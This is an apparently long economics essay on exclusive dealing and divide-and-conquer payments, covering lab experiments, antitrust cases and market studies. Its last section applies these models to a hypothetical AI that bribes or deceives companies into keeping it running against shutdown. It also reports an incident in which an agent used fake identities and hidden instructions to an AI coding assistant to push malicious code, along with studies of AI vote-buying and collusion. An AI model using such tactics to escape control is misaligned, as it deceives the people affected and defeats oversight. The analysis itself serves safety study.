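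Participants' previous play also affected the results. In an earlier version of the experiment, described in Boone and colleagues' 2009 working paper *Naked Exclusion: Towards a Behavioral Approach to Exclusive Dealing*, every group first played with equal offers. Approaching customers in turn then increased exclusion only if the second customer could not see the first offer. Boone and colleagues suggest that customers had done fairly well under equal offers and came to expect similar results. Landeo's survey repeats this finding, but Boone and colleagues say their later data supersede it.

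The journal version, *Naked exclusion in the lab* (2014), confirms that offers made in turn exclude more often and cost far more than predicted. The theory fits much better once it allows for customers being more likely to accept higher payments. In the basic theory, a customer is certain either to accept a given offer or to refuse it. If there is always some chance that she will refuse, the incumbent has to weigh a smaller payment against a greater risk of failure.

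*Manufacturers' Dilemma Falling into Exclusive-Offer Competition* (Kitamura, Matsushima and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent experiment on a similar problem among sellers, in which manufacturers compete to sign exclusive contracts. Exclusion was more likely when the manufacturers had more bargaining power or more differentiated products. They could have done well if they had all offered unattractive contracts, but the more they stood to earn from this, the more likely they were to compete intensely for exclusivity. The parties who fail to coordinate are the ones making the offers, so the experiment does not show how easily one of them can divide its customers.

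### Small stakes and groups of two

A customer's loss of 335 points in Copenhagen was worth 6.70 Danish kroner, or about 90 euro cents. When the first customer had refused, second customers who signed received about 350 points on average, slightly more than that loss. Refusing such a payment would have cost them only a few cents, so they could afford to be kind or spiteful. Customers who stood to lose thousands of euros might accept more readily, but an incumbent with that much at stake could also raise its offer slightly to avoid a refusal.

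The small size of the group is a more serious limitation. With two customers, each is uncertain about only one other person, which keeps the price between zero and the full loss. In the treatment with equal offers, most payments were between 136 and 235 points, and customers refused 64% of them. Refusing was therefore worth about 0.64 × 335 = 214 points, slightly more than the typical offer.

In a large group, a customer can predict much more accurately what share of the others will sign, so the price is more likely to be near one of the extremes. In the 1991 example, the incumbent needs 86 of 100 customers. Suppose each would lose 335 points. If a customer expects each of the other 99 to sign with a probability of 90%, there is about a 12% chance that fewer than 86 of them will sign, and signing costs her about 40 points on average. If she puts the probability at 80%, that chance is about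 95% and signing costs her about 317 points. The payments of about 250 points in Copenhagen are therefore a poor guide to the price in a market with many customers, which could be much lower or higher.

Smith found that the number of customers made no significant difference, but studied only groups small enough for a laboratory, so the finding is not much help here.

### Testing payments for decisive votes

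When one signature is enough, the two customers are in the same position as a committee of two in which a single yes vote passes a harmful proposal. The Copenhagen treatments with simultaneous offers therefore also test flat payments in such a committee. They do not test Dal Bó's scheme, because a customer's payment depended only on whether she signed, not on whether her signature was decisive.

A small change to the Copenhagen design would test his scheme. The incumbent could promise each customer 336 points if she is the only one to sign and 1 point if both sign. Signing would then leave her one point better off whatever the other customer did. According to the theory, both would sign and the incumbent would pay 2 points in total, instead of the 250 or more it typically paid.

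In a committee of two, however, a single refusal makes the other signature decisive. A fairer test of the scheme would have five members and require three votes, so that one member could refuse without triggering any of the large payments. Suppose the buyer makes Dal Bó's offer to this committee and each member refuses 29% of the time, the rate at which customers in Copenhagen refused payments above 335 when both decided at once. The proposal would then pass 85% of the time. Exactly three members would vote yes 30% of the time, and the buyer would owe each of them the 10 promised for a decisive vote. It would pay about 9 on average instead of 0.05. That is still far below the 30 it would need to guarantee success with flat payments, but the buyer would no longer be certain to win.

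The experimenters would need to vary the size of the small payment for every yes vote, because a member offered only a penny loses almost nothing by refusing. They would also have to make the promise of the larger payment believable, for example by holding the buyer's money themselves. They could then run separate sessions in which participants had to trust the buyer to pay. Asking members how they expect their colleagues to vote would help distinguish those who refuse on principle from those who have misunderstood the offer.

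Flat offers under majority rule need a separate test, because the low price that Louis-Sidois and Musolff predict depends on several rounds of reasoning about what the others will accept. First customers in Copenhagen were right not to assume that everyone else would follow the theory, and committee members might be just as cautious.

Letting the members talk would give the clearest comparison between the two kinds of payment. In theory, if three members agree to vote no, their agreement holds against a flat payment of 1 but fails if the buyer pays for decisive votes. However, each of the three would gain only a penny by breaking the agreement, which may not be enough to make them break a promise they have just made to each other.

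## Exclusive dealing and loyalty rebates in court and in market data

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides how many signatures will keep the rival out. In a real market, a plaintiff or researcher has to work this out from contracts, sales figures and testimony. To show that a seller bought exclusivity cheaply, they must show that the rival needed a large volume of sales to survive, that no customer was big enough to provide it alone, that the contracts covered enough of the market to leave the rival short, and that customers received less than they lost. Even then, the contracts may have had an ordinary business purpose.

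Rasmusen and colleagues, who proposed the theory, were the first to warn that it doesn't fit the leading American cases. In their published reply, they compared it with the three most important Supreme Court decisions on exclusive dealing and found that the facts of all three violated its assumptions. Their longer version gives the details.

| Case | Exclusive arrangement | Why the theory does not fit |
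|---|---|---|
| Standard Stations (1949) | Petrol stations bought only from Standard Oil | Standard sold less than a quarter of the petrol in the western United States, and over 75 competitors remained |
| Tampa Electric (1961) | A utility agreed to buy its coal from one supplier for 20 years | The contract covered about 1% of the regional coal market |
| Jefferson Parish (1984) | A hospital used one group of anaesthetists | The area had at least 20 hospitals, and about 70% of patients in one part of it went elsewhere |

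None of these sellers could have expected to leave its rivals with too few customers. Rasmusen and colleagues thought the hospital was most likely using exclusivity to get its anaesthetists to cooperate. They concluded that the theory does not justify banning exclusive contracts without examining the facts of each case.

In *Lorain Journal* (1951), the only newspaper in Lorain, Ohio, refused to carry advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a new local radio station. The court ruled against the newspaper. Critics of the ruling argued that advertisers would have demanded too much money to give up the station. Rasmusen and colleagues answer that the newspaper could have won their agreement cheaply if each advertiser expected the others to comply.

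They also give three reasons to doubt this explanation. Advertisers in a small town should be able to organise fairly easily, although there were at least 54 of them. The station was already on the air, so advertisers would have wanted some compensation for giving it up. By one estimate, the boycott reduced the station's revenue by only about 15%. The station's return on equity was 2% in one year of the boycott and 11% in the other, which may or may not have been enough to keep it open.

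### Exclusivity without payment

The newspaper threatened to withhold something its advertisers needed, rather than paying them. Threats were also important in three later cases that fit the theory better than the Supreme Court's.

In *United States of America v. Dentsply International, Inc*, Weis (2005), writing for a federal appeals court, ruled against a maker of artificial teeth. *ZF Meritor, LLC v. Eaton Corporation*, reproduced by FindLaw, concerned gearboxes for heavy lorries. The court upheld a jury's verdict against Eaton in 2012, by two votes to one according to *A 200-Page Antitrust Decision From the Third Circuit*. In *McWane, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, Marcus (2015) upheld an order against a maker of iron pipe fittings.

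| | Dentsply | Eaton | McWane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | 23 dealers | All four North American truck makers | All its distributors |
| Length | Either side could stop at any time | At least five years | No fixed term |
| Payment | None for exclusivity | Rebates, plus $3.5 million in advance, split between two customers | None for exclusivity |
| Penalty for buying elsewhere | Loss of Dentsply's teeth, and sometimes its other products | Loss of rebates, and possibly of supply | Loss of rebates, or of supply for up to 12 weeks |
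| Rival's market share | 5% for the largest | Limited to 8% | Just under 10% in 2011 |

Dentsply had 75 to 80% of the American market for artificial teeth by revenue and told its dealers not to add other brands. One dealer, Atlanta Dental, wanted to stock a rival brand that its customers had asked for, but dropped the plan because Dentsply accounted for over 90% of its revenue from teeth. Another dealer, Zahn, was selling $8 million of Dentsply's teeth when a rival offered it a line with projected sales of $1.2 million. Dentsply did not need to compensate either dealer, since each would have lost far more by refusing than by obeying.

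The dealers might have been able to resist the policy together. The five largest accounted for 83% of Dentsply's sales, and Dentsply had once dropped a plan to sell directly to dental laboratories because it feared that dealers would retaliate by refusing its other products. The policy probably survived partly because each dealer faced Dentsply's threat alone. The case resembles the theory in this respect, although the dealers obeyed to avoid a loss that Dentsply itself would have imposed.

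The evidence on economies of scale is weaker. About a dozen manufacturers stayed in business, and the trial court thought they could sell directly to laboratories. On appeal, the Justice Department claimed that Dentsply's policy had closed 78 to 87% of dealer outlets to rivals. Weis accepted that rivals could survive on direct sales but found that they could not seriously threaten Dentsply without the main dealers. Experts for both sides testified that prices would fall if the policy ended, so the policy could have harmed customers without driving any rival out of the market.

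Dentsply said that exclusivity helped dealers promote its teeth. Both courts rejected this as a pretext. Some dealers were allowed to keep selling competing brands they had carried before the policy began, and they were no less efficient than the exclusive dealers.

McWane's case offers better evidence on scale. McWane was the only maker of American-made fittings until Star entered the market in 2009. Star had no foundry of its own and paid six others to make its fittings, which cost more. One McWane executive wrote that the company had to keep Star from reaching a "critical market mass". McWane then told distributors they might lose their rebates or their supply if they bought American-made fittings from Star. The two largest distributors, which together had about 60% of the distribution market, stopped most of their purchases from Star. Some distributors turned Star down even when it offered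 a larger rebate than McWane.

Star reached about 5% of the market in 2010 and just under 10% in 2011. It estimated that without McWane's policy it would have sold two and a half times as much in 2010 and three times as much in 2011. Star thought its sales were too low to justify buying a foundry, so it never bought one. Meanwhile, McWane raised its prices although its production costs had not changed.

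Joshua Wright, a commissioner at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), dissented from the agency's decision. He agreed that the policy had hurt Star, but said the FTC had not shown that a company without its own foundry was too small to compete effectively. Star had entered the market and grown. This is a serious objection to using the case as evidence for the theory. Marcus had to decide only whether substantial evidence supported the majority, not whether Wright had the better economic argument. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2016, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *McWane Inc v FTC* (2016). The Chamber, a business lobby, had argued that the ruling might discourage exclusive contracts that benefit suppliers, distributors and consumers.

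McWane said it carried out its threat only once, against a distributor whose Tulsa branch had bought from Star. Like a promise to pay for decisive votes, the threat cost little because the distributors mostly obeyed. If all of them had defied McWane at once, it could have punished them only by giving up most of its sales.

### Four truck makers

Eaton's contracts are harder to explain by customers' failure to coordinate, because only four companies in North America bought heavy-duty gearboxes directly. Eaton signed contracts with all four after demand for new lorries fell by 40 to 50%. Three had to buy roughly 90% of their gearboxes from Eaton to earn its rebates. The fourth, Volvo, made some gearboxes itself and had a target of 70 to 78%. The lorry makers also agreed to favour Eaton in their catalogues. Two had to remove competing products, although one of them kept a rival's gearboxes in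 its printed catalogue.

ZF Meritor, Eaton's only significant competitor, calculated that the contracts limited it to 8% of the market and that it could not survive on less than 10%. Its owners dissolved the business at the end of 2003, and the one that still sold gearboxes left the market in 2007.

With only four customers in the market, one could probably have saved ZF Meritor by buying more from it. Suppose the four had been the same size and each had bought 8% of its gearboxes from ZF Meritor. If one had doubled its share to 16%, ZF Meritor would have reached 10% of the market. Each truck maker would then have been pivotal, like a committee member when the vote must be unanimous, and could have demanded full compensation for any loss Eaton's monopoly caused it.

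But the truck makers may not have lost much. They compete with one another, so they could pass some of the higher cost on to truck buyers. Some added $150 or $200 to the price of trucks with ZF Meritor gearboxes, and a Volvo executive testified that Volvo had kept part of the savings from Eaton's products. Still, not all of them signed willingly. One felt that Eaton was holding it "hostage", because no truck maker could satisfy its customers without some Eaton gearboxes.

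Eaton had a more innocent explanation. Its average prices were always lower than ZF Meritor's but never below its own costs, and ZF Meritor's gearboxes needed frequent repairs. The contracts also let a truck maker buy elsewhere if Eaton could not match a better offer, although some truck makers' officials testified that this right was worthless in practice. The majority held that low prices did not decide the case because the contracts restricted rivals in other ways. It also acknowledged that exclusive contracts are often efficient. They can guarantee supplies, make costs predictable and encourage a manufacturer to invest in its dealers by keeping rivals from benefiting from that investment.

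### Customers who share the monopoly profit

A seller may also pay its customers well for helping to exclude a rival, while the people they sell to bear the loss. DeGraba (2010), in *Naked Exclusion by an Input Supplier*, models a dominant supplier that pays competing manufacturers not to use a small rival's component. To sign a manufacturer, the supplier must pay as much as that manufacturer could earn by being the only one to use the rival's component.

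Suppose either of two manufacturers could earn an extra 5 in this way. The dominant supplier pays them 10 in total, which is worthwhile if excluding the rival raises its profit by more than 10. The pricing rule is the same as in the committee of five, but the price does not fall to zero because a manufacturer that refuses alone can still earn 5.

DeGraba finds that the manufacturers are better off with such payments than under a ban on exclusivity, but worse off if the supplier threatens them instead. Consumers can lose even if the rival stays in the market, because if the contracts cover 90% of each manufacturer's output, the supplier can charge the monopoly price on that 90%.

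Intel's dealings with computer makers fit this account better than the idea that Intel bought exclusivity cheaply. DeGraba quotes the FTC's allegation that Intel could charge computer makers more for its processors when they did not have to compete with machines using processors from AMD, its smaller rival. Intel gave the computer makers rebates for buying all or most of their processors from it. In a 2010 complaint against Dell, the SEC alleged that Intel's payments for exclusivity had reached 76% of Dell's operating income in one quarter. Dell settled without admitting or denying the charges.

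The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009. The EU's General Court upheld the decision in 2014, but in 2017 the Court of Justice told it to reconsider whether Intel's rebates could exclude an equally efficient rival. The General Court annulled the fine in 2022 because of errors in the Commission's analysis, and the Court of Justice rejected the Commission's appeal in October 2024. The Commission failed to prove its case on the rebates, but the courts did not find them harmless. In 2023 the Commission imposed a new fine of about €376 million for a separate practice, paying manufacturers to delay or cancel products containing AMD's processors.

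Google paid even more, giving its partners over $26 billion in 2021 to make it the default search engine on phones and browsers. In August 2024 an American judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had used these contracts to protect its monopoly in internet search unlawfully. The contracts covered about half of American searches, and Mehta found that they denied rivals the volume of searches they needed to improve, so economies of scale plausibly mattered. But Apple was a pivotal partner, large enough to give a rival that volume by itself, and Google paid it a high price, about $20 billion in 2022.

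Partners might also have chosen Google for its quality, without being paid. In September 2025 Mehta banned exclusive contracts but let Google keep paying for default placement, and both sides later appealed. A ban on exclusivity would address the problem more directly if partners had signed for little money because they feared being the only ones to refuse. Partners who share the profits have a reason to keep choosing Google even without an exclusive contract.

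In 2000, Segal and Whinston named Ticketmaster as a possible example of exclusionary contracts. Ticketmaster has long signed concert venues to exclusive contracts lasting several years, and there are many more venues than truck makers, so probably few of them are pivotal. In May 2024 the US government and a group of states sued Live Nation, which had merged with Ticketmaster in 2010. They alleged that the company used long exclusive contracts to keep out competitors, and that venues feared losing Live Nation's concerts if they chose another ticket seller. But venues also receive advances and a share of the fees that ticket buyers pay. A venue could therefore gain from a contract that harms concertgoers, so its decision to sign can be explained without assuming that it was paid little.

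### Discounts for loyal customers

Loyalty rebates reward customers for buying a large share of what they need from one seller. Unlike an up-front payment for exclusivity, which binds a customer before the rival arrives, a simple rebate lets the customer wait for the rival's offer and then decide whether the rebate is worth more.

Ide, Montero and Figueroa (2016), in *Discounts as a Barrier to Entry*, argue that this difference is decisive. They show that rebates cannot exclude an efficient rival unless customers also commit to a payment they owe whatever they buy. In the example with three customers, each could leave when the rival arrived and lose only the rebate. A rival with lower costs could match any rebate that left the incumbent with a profit, so it would enter, and no customer would have to worry about what the others had signed. Ide and colleagues find that the result holds even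 with economies of scale or intense competition among the customers, both of which can make exclusive contracts harmful.

Eaton's contracts do not clearly meet this condition. If a truck maker missed its target for a year, Eaton could demand repayment of everything the truck maker had saved under the contract. Eaton had also paid two truck makers in advance. Leaving could therefore cost a truck maker more than its future discounts.

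A rebate can also be hard to match when the rival can compete for only part of a customer's business. Suppose a dominant seller has a list price of $10 a unit and takes 10% off the whole bill if a shop buys at least 90 units. A shop that buys 100 units pays $900. Its customers insist on the dominant brand for most purchases, so a rival can supply at most 20 of the 100 units.

If the shop buys those 20 units from the rival, it pays the dominant seller $800 for the other 80. The rival can then charge no more than $100 for the 20, or $5 each, although the dominant seller's average price is $9. A rival whose costs are $6 a unit would lose money at that price, but if it could supply 40 units, it could charge up to $7.50 each and make a profit. In *A Unifying Analytical Framework for Loyalty Rebates*, Scott Morton and Abrahamson therefore argue that courts should look at the discount, the threshold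 for earning it and the share of the customer's purchases that rivals can compete for. They think the usual comparisons of price with marginal cost are unlikely to reveal the effect on competition.

The list price matters too. If the seller would have charged $9 without the rebate scheme, the "discount" is a $1 penalty on disloyal customers. Ide and colleagues' result is most persuasive when rivals can compete for all of a customer's purchases and the list price is not artificially high.

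A year earlier, Elhauge and Wickelgren (2015) had reached a less reassuring conclusion in *Robust Exclusion and Market Division Through Loyalty Discounts*. They consider a seller that promises loyal customers a fixed discount from the price it charges everyone else. Suppose 80 customers are loyal, 20 are not, and each buys one unit. If the seller cuts its ordinary price by $1 to win the other 20, it must also charge the loyal customers $1 less, so it loses $80 on them. It would often do better to leave the 20 to the rival, which then has less reason to keep its own price low.

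Each customer who accepts such a discount makes price cuts more expensive for the seller, which raises prices for all the others. This is an externality like the one in the committee. Elhauge and Wickelgren find that the discounts can have this effect even if customers don't commit to the seller. If customers do commit, the discounts can also prevent entry in some conditions where ordinary exclusive contracts cannot. Elhauge and Wickelgren disagree with Ide and colleagues partly because the two groups study different contracts. A discount measured from other customers' prices changes how the seller competes for those customers.

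A seller might also prefer a rebate to full exclusivity because it can then control more precisely how much of the market it closes. *Market-Share Contracts, Exclusive Dealing, and the Integer Problem* (Chen and Shaffer, 2018) gives the example of a seller that wants to close 60% of a market with four equal customers. Exclusive contracts with two of them would close 50%, and contracts with three would close 75%. The seller can get exactly 60% by requiring all four to buy 60% of their supplies from it, or three of them to buy 80%.

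The seller pays more per committed unit for partial exclusivity than for full exclusivity. A customer that commits 60% of its purchases makes the rival less likely to enter, which hurts the customer on the other 40%, so the seller has to compensate it for that loss too. But its signature also hurts the other signed customers on their uncommitted purchases, and the seller doesn't have to compensate them for this.

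When a seller must offer every customer the same contract, Segal and Whinston found that full exclusivity is unprofitable if customers can coordinate. Chen and Shaffer report from their earlier work that requiring customers to buy a certain share of their purchases from the seller can still be profitable. Innes and Sexton's proposal to ban discriminatory offers might therefore be less effective against loyalty rebates than against exclusive contracts.

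### Beer, cars and chocolate bars

Court cases are a biased sample because exclusive contracts that cause no trouble rarely lead to lawsuits. Studies of whole markets avoid this bias, and their findings are more varied. John Asker's *Diagnosing Foreclosure due to Exclusive Dealing* (2016) examined beer distribution in Chicago, where some distributors carried only one large brewer's brands, and found no evidence that these arrangements had shut out rival brewers. Even where exclusive distribution is common, rivals may have other ways to reach customers.

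In *Exclusive Dealing as a Barrier to Entry?* (2016), Laura Nurski and Frank Verboven estimated how much a dense network of European car dealers helps a manufacturer's sales, then simulated a ban on exclusive dealing. In the simulation, sales shifted from the large European manufacturers to smaller entrants, and consumers gained substantially, mostly because they could find more brands close to home. No manufacturer had a reason to insist on exclusivity by itself, but the industry as a whole could gain from it because each manufacturer benefits when the others keep their dealers exclusive. The study supports the idea that exclusive dealing can make entry harder. But the externality it finds is between manufacturers, so it doesn't support the idea that one seller exploited dealers who could not coordinate.

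Christopher Conlon and Julie Mortimer, in *Efficiency and Foreclosure Effects of Vertical Rebates* (2021), studied a rebate that the chocolate maker Mars offered a vending machine operator. They removed some of Mars's products from machines in a field experiment and combined the results with models of how consumers choose and how the operator stocks its machines. The rebate encouraged the operator to restock more often, which benefited consumers, but it also led the operator to drop competing products. Overall, it raised the industry's profits and left consumers better off, though by less than the best possible arrangement would have.

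The vending study shows that a rebate can exclude a rival's products and still have benefits, so exclusion alone does not prove that a contract is harmful. But the study covers a single operator, and the argument that a seller can buy exclusivity cheaply depends on what many customers expect one another to do. To test that argument, researchers would need to know what the seller paid each customer, what each customer would have gained if the rival had grown, and how many others each customer expected to sign.

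## How well the models fit an AI offering side deals

Suppose an AI system has aims of its own and runs on computers belonging to five companies. If at least three of them keep hosting it, it can pursue those aims, and each of the five loses 10. If three refuse, it stops running. The AI offers the companies money, services such as software and research, or protection from whatever it does next. This is the committee of five with an AI as the buyer. The targets could also be governments or individual engineers.

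The case is hypothetical, but several authors have discussed parts of it. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models a conflict between people who want to restrict AI and an AI industry that benefits from their divisions. The two sides fight a series of battles, and a side that splits into more groups is weaker in each one. By the paper's formula, a movement facing a united opponent with twice its total strength wins 33% of the time if it is united and about 17% if it is split into three groups. Uniting requires an upfront sacrifice, so members who think they will lose anyway stay out, which Park and Tegmark call defeatism. In their account, the industry influences what people believe, for instance by portraying AI as inevitable, but the model doesn't include bribes.

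Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is about people who use AI to seize power. A summary of the report, *AI-enabled coups*, notes that even dictators now rely on others to stay in power. Forethought argues that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Leaders would then no longer need to buy the cooperation of people whose joint refusal might have stopped a coup.

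Much of the writing on deals with AI systems concerns offers people make to an AI, rather than offers an AI makes to people. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes proposals to give a scheming model money or computing power if it does its job in good faith or turns itself in. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* suggests that a paid AI could help its developers discover that it doesn't share their goals.

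Economists built these models for lobbyists, monopolists and takeover bidders. The prices below are inferred from the models, so they don't settle what an AI would have to pay to win over a majority, and they are reliable only to the extent that an AI resembles those buyers.

### How many refusals would stop it

The buyer can pay such low prices only when it doesn't need everyone to agree. How many of the five companies an AI would need depends on where it can run. It would need all five if any one of them could shut it down, but only one if it could run on any single company's computers. In the second case, all five would have to refuse together to stop it.

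| Companies that must accept | Cost of guaranteed success with flat payments | Cost with payments for decisive acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 |

A developer can stop an AI that runs only on its own servers, so the models of majority bribery don't apply yet. The AI would have to win over the developer, or enough of the people inside it. Once copies are running elsewhere, no single developer or state may be able to stop them, and the AI moves up the table. Refusing a deal therefore matters most early on, when the company refusing may also have the least reason to worry.

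The threshold may also be unclear. Suppose each company that hosts the AI adds 20 percentage points to its chance of success. A company then loses 2 on average by accepting, whatever the others do, so the AI can get all five acceptances for slightly more than 10, while the companies together lose 50. This works without promises about decisive votes or pessimistic expectations, because each company ignores the average loss of 8 that its acceptance imposes on the other four.

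### What happens to those who refuse

If the AI's success would harm everyone, as assumed here, accepting its offer hurts those who refuse. Smaller deals can hurt them too. For example, a company that gets better software from the AI may take customers from competitors that refused, which gives those competitors a reason to accept.

Other services would also benefit governments that made no deal. If the AI gave one government a new medicine that soon reached every country, the others would gain by leaving the deal to that government. The AI would then face the good takeover bidder's problem, and too few governments might agree. So the direction of the externality depends on what the AI offers and what it would do after succeeding. An AI free to choose its offers would do better to offer benefits it could withhold from those who refuse.

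### Promises from a buyer nobody can sue

A lobbyist who breaks a promise may lose her reputation, and a company that breaks a contract can be sued. An AI system is not a legal person under current law, so a target probably couldn't sue it. An AI that had succeeded might also no longer need the target's goodwill.

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an article on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines a young AI that humans could still shut down offering them a large share of the universe's resources if they let it grow. The article argues that they should refuse, partly because the AI probably wouldn't value keeping promises for its own sake. This is a prediction about systems nobody has built, but a target doesn't need to be sure of it to discount the offer. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* makes the same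 point about human promises to an AI, which must be larger if the AI doubts it will be paid. A company that sees a one in five chance of payment would want a promise of 50 to cover a loss of 10.

The AI can avoid the problem by paying before it succeeds. It could pay on the spot, as in Chen and Zápal's model, or lock the money in a smart contract. Its credible offers then depend on what it owns today, not on V, the value of success. To promise three companies 10 each for decisive acceptances, it needs about 30 in hand, although it expects to get nearly all of it back. An AI that could gain a lot but owns little is in a weak position, unless a person or company with money acts for it.

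Experiments with language models give some idea of how unenforced promises turn out. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had five AI agents play a game in which they contributed to a shared pool and every five rounds elected a manager who could reward or punish the others. The researchers told every agent to maximise its own earnings and let candidates message voters privately.

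When the manager's job was unpaid, only Claude and Qwen offered private deals. When it paid five tokens a round, five of the six models did, all except GPT-4o. Among the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could follow from vote to reward, both sides kept their word in only 18%. Voters broke 39% and managers broke 33%. The experiment used older models and only five trials per setup, with no measure of how much results varied between trials. It shows that language models will offer favours for votes when the rules reward it. But the elected manager didn't necessarily harm the voters, and nobody offered to pay for decisive votes.

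AI voters can also learn whom to distrust. In the repeated negotiations in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), language models voted for an adversary's proposals 15 to 28% of the time and for honest proposers' 48 to 60% of the time. They often rejected offers that would have left them better off than no deal. An AI with a bad record might therefore fail to buy agreement even at a fair price.

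### Decisive votes and secret deals

An AI could identify the decisive votes in a legislature whose members voted openly. Decisions about hosting, inspections or export licences are harder to count, because they happen at different times and the threshold may become clear only afterwards, if at all. The AI might observe the targets' actions better than a human buyer could, but that would not be enough to identify which targets had made the difference. A target would also have to trust the AI's count, unless software or a third party could check it.

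Targets who took money from an AI would usually want to hide it. As with a human buyer, secrecy would undermine divide-and-conquer offers and surplus flat payments, but it would not undermine promises to pay for decisive votes if each target believed the promise.

Secrecy may even help an AI that relies on each target expecting the others to accept, because a company negotiating alone cannot easily check the AI's claim that three others have already agreed.

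### One AI or several

Dal Bó's free capture disappears when there is more than one buyer. A rival AI that would lose if the first one succeeded could pay companies to refuse, and each side would have to outbid the other. Humans might then keep some bargaining power, unless the rivals made a deal with each other.

Tests of whether AI agents collude have had mixed results. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) cites a February 2026 report by Andon Labs on a simulated vending business, in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents. But in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), language models that set prices stopped coordinating when their number rose from two to five. Pairing a language model with a simpler trial-and-error program also prevented coordination, but pairing a larger language model with a smaller one did not.

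Setting prices is a poor guide to what copies of a single model would do, because they may share aims as well as abilities. If so, thousands of copies could act as one buyer. We don't know whether the first AI systems able to make such offers would be rivals, and we can't tell from the number of companies building them.

### When success would cost a target everything

Every price so far assumes that enough money can make up for the loss θ. Money can't do that if the AI's success would kill the target or leave her with no way to keep or spend what she earned. The following argument extends the pricing rule to that case, but this is an inference, because economists designed these models for losses that money can cover.

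Suppose each member of a five-person committee would lose 1,000. Each would have so little time to enjoy the AI's money that no payment would be worth more than 5 to her.

| Other members who accept | She refuses | She accepts the largest useful payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | −995 |
| 3 or 4 | −1,000 | −995 |

In the middle row, no amount of money makes acceptance safe, so paying for decisive votes doesn't work. Paying three members in full fails for the same reason. Approaching members one at a time also fails, because the AI cannot credibly threaten to buy the last votes if someone refuses.

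In the bottom row, she still has a reason to accept. If three others are going to accept, she loses everything anyway and may as well take the 5. Five acceptances are therefore still an equilibrium, and expecting others to accept can still trap people into accepting when the AI's other methods have failed.

This trap is more fragile than the previous one, however, because a little doubt about whether her colleagues will accept is enough to make her refuse. She accepts only if her chance of being decisive is below 0.5%. If she thinks each colleague is equally likely to accept, she takes the money when she puts that likelihood at about 97% or more. She would also take it at 3% or less, since the AI would almost certainly fail.

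Large groups are less well protected. Suppose the AI needs 51 of 101 people and each accepts with 70% probability. Each person then has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of being decisive and would accept a payment worth 0.02 to them.

Promising members protection could be more effective than paying them, if they believed the promise. Suppose the AI promises that members who accept will lose only 400 if it succeeds, while the rest lose 1,000. A member who thinks each colleague is as likely to accept as refuse then does better to accept, even without payment. She loses 400 if her acceptance is decisive, but accepting reduces her loss by 600 if the AI would have succeeded without her. This works like an exit consent, but it depends on the kind of promise that an AI would have least reason to keep after succeeding.

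The argument about total loss also assumes that a decisive target knows her acceptance leads to disaster. If accepting raised the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, her expected loss would be 1, and a payment worth 5 would more than cover it. People accept small risks of death for money in many jobs. An AI that needed a thousand such acceptances might be able to buy each one at an ordinary price.

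### Targets who do not know what they are selling

In the models, targets know what they will lose if the buyer succeeds. An AI could avoid compensating them for that loss by concealing it. A company that rents computers to an apparently normal customer charges the market rate, whatever the customer intends to do with them. The AI then doesn't need to exploit anyone's fear of being the only one to refuse.

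In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw an AI agent try to get agreement by deception. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which AI agents tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge. In ten of them, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Most of these actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to open-source software and created fake identities to press the maintainer, the person responsible for the project, into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

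A student named Sinan Can Demir had warned the maintainer about the code. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), a second account run by the agent then defended the code, claiming to have reviewed it independently. Demir didn't realise he was arguing with an AI, and he began to doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help examine it, and confirmed that it was malicious.

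AISI's account shows how an AI might create the expectations that the cheaper schemes rely on. An agent that can pose as several satisfied users can also pose as several companies that have already accepted. This trick fails if targets can check with one another through channels the AI doesn't control. The case was not a test of majority bribery, because the account mentions no offer of payment and the maintainer alone could reject the change.

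The agent was trying to complete its task, and AISI had deliberately given it internet access and switched off some safeguards. AISI was unsure how well the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The incident is therefore weak evidence that AI systems have aims of their own, but better evidence that they can try to win a person's agreement by deceit without being told to.

Some of the agent's other messages contained hidden instructions for the developer's AI coding assistant. A target who lets an AI make decisions for her could therefore end up agreeing to an offer without hearing it.

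Persuasion can also change what targets think they are giving up. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. AI moved people's views on policy 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with an AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with about 7 pence for talking with a professional canvasser.

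Much of the AI's advantage seemed to come from how much information it provided. Its advantage over debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write short messages at human speed. The AI's effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 in a group surveyed again after a median of ten months. An AI might therefore persuade people before a single vote but find it hard to keep their support for years.

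Giving away part of a £1 bonus is also very different from giving up control of a company or a country, so the experiments do not show that an AI could talk someone into a large loss. People on the other side can use AI for advice, as Demir did.

### Penalties and conscience

If the target's conscience troubled her about helping, the AI would have to offer her more, just as the buyer in Dal Bó's committee must offer more to a member who suffers a personal loss from voting yes. This would be true even if she would lose everything should the AI succeed, as long as she would still mind having helped.

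Legal penalties are less dependable, because the AI's success might end the courts. Suppose a company pays a fine of 20 for accepting, but only if the AI fails. The company is then in a similar position to Rasmusen and Ramseyer's legislators, who lose something by voting for a bill that fails. With flat payments, the cost of guaranteeing success rises from 30 to 50, because the AI has to offer two companies 20 each and a third 10. But if the companies all expect the AI to succeed, they also expect to escape the fine, so they can still accept for a penny.

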